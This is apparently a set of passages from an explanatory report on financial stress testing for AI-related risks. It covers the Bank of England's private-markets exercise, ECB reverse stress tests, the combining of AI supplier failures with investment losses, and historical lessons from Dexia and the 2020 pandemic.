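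Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes a test of private markets that is already under way and due to finish in 2027. It covers asset managers, investors and banks, and its scenario is a deep global recession in which AI companies lose value and AI development slows. Testing all three groups together should reveal losses that firms pass on to one another, which separate tests would miss. AI is also one option for the next exercise of this kind, but the Bank of England has not decided.

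None of the exercises described so far combines a technical failure with a fall in AI investments, though there are good reasons to try it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that several weaknesses could cause trouble at the same time, because AI financing is linking different markets, while common technologies and suppliers are linking firms. Adding the results of two separate tests would miss any extra damage from the combination, for example if a bank's main AI supplier failed after bond losses had used up the bank's spare capital.

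For its 2026 test, the ECB asked 110 banks to describe what could reduce their capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points, for example from 15 to 12 percent of their risk-weighted assets, according to the Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL. Banks often named wars and disruptions to energy and supply chains, and cyberattacks stood out among the non-financial risks.

Working backwards from a given loss is also useful for this estimate, because nobody knows the feedback ratio. For the lasting loss to reach 1 percent of annual output, with the other assumptions unchanged, the feedback ratio would have to be 0.70 or the failure would have to last more than nine weeks. People who disagree about the ratio can still discuss whether either is plausible.

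Stress tests of banks have a mixed record. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the European test, which measured capital. But Dexia's most urgent problem was a run. By October it could no longer borrow enough short-term money, and governments had to break it up.

In the pandemic, by contrast, large American banks fared better than expected. The harshest scenario in the Federal Reserve's original 2020 stress test had unemployment peaking at 10 percent. The actual rate reached nearly 15 percent that April, yet the banks kept plenty of capital, mostly because government payments helped households and firms keep repaying their loans.
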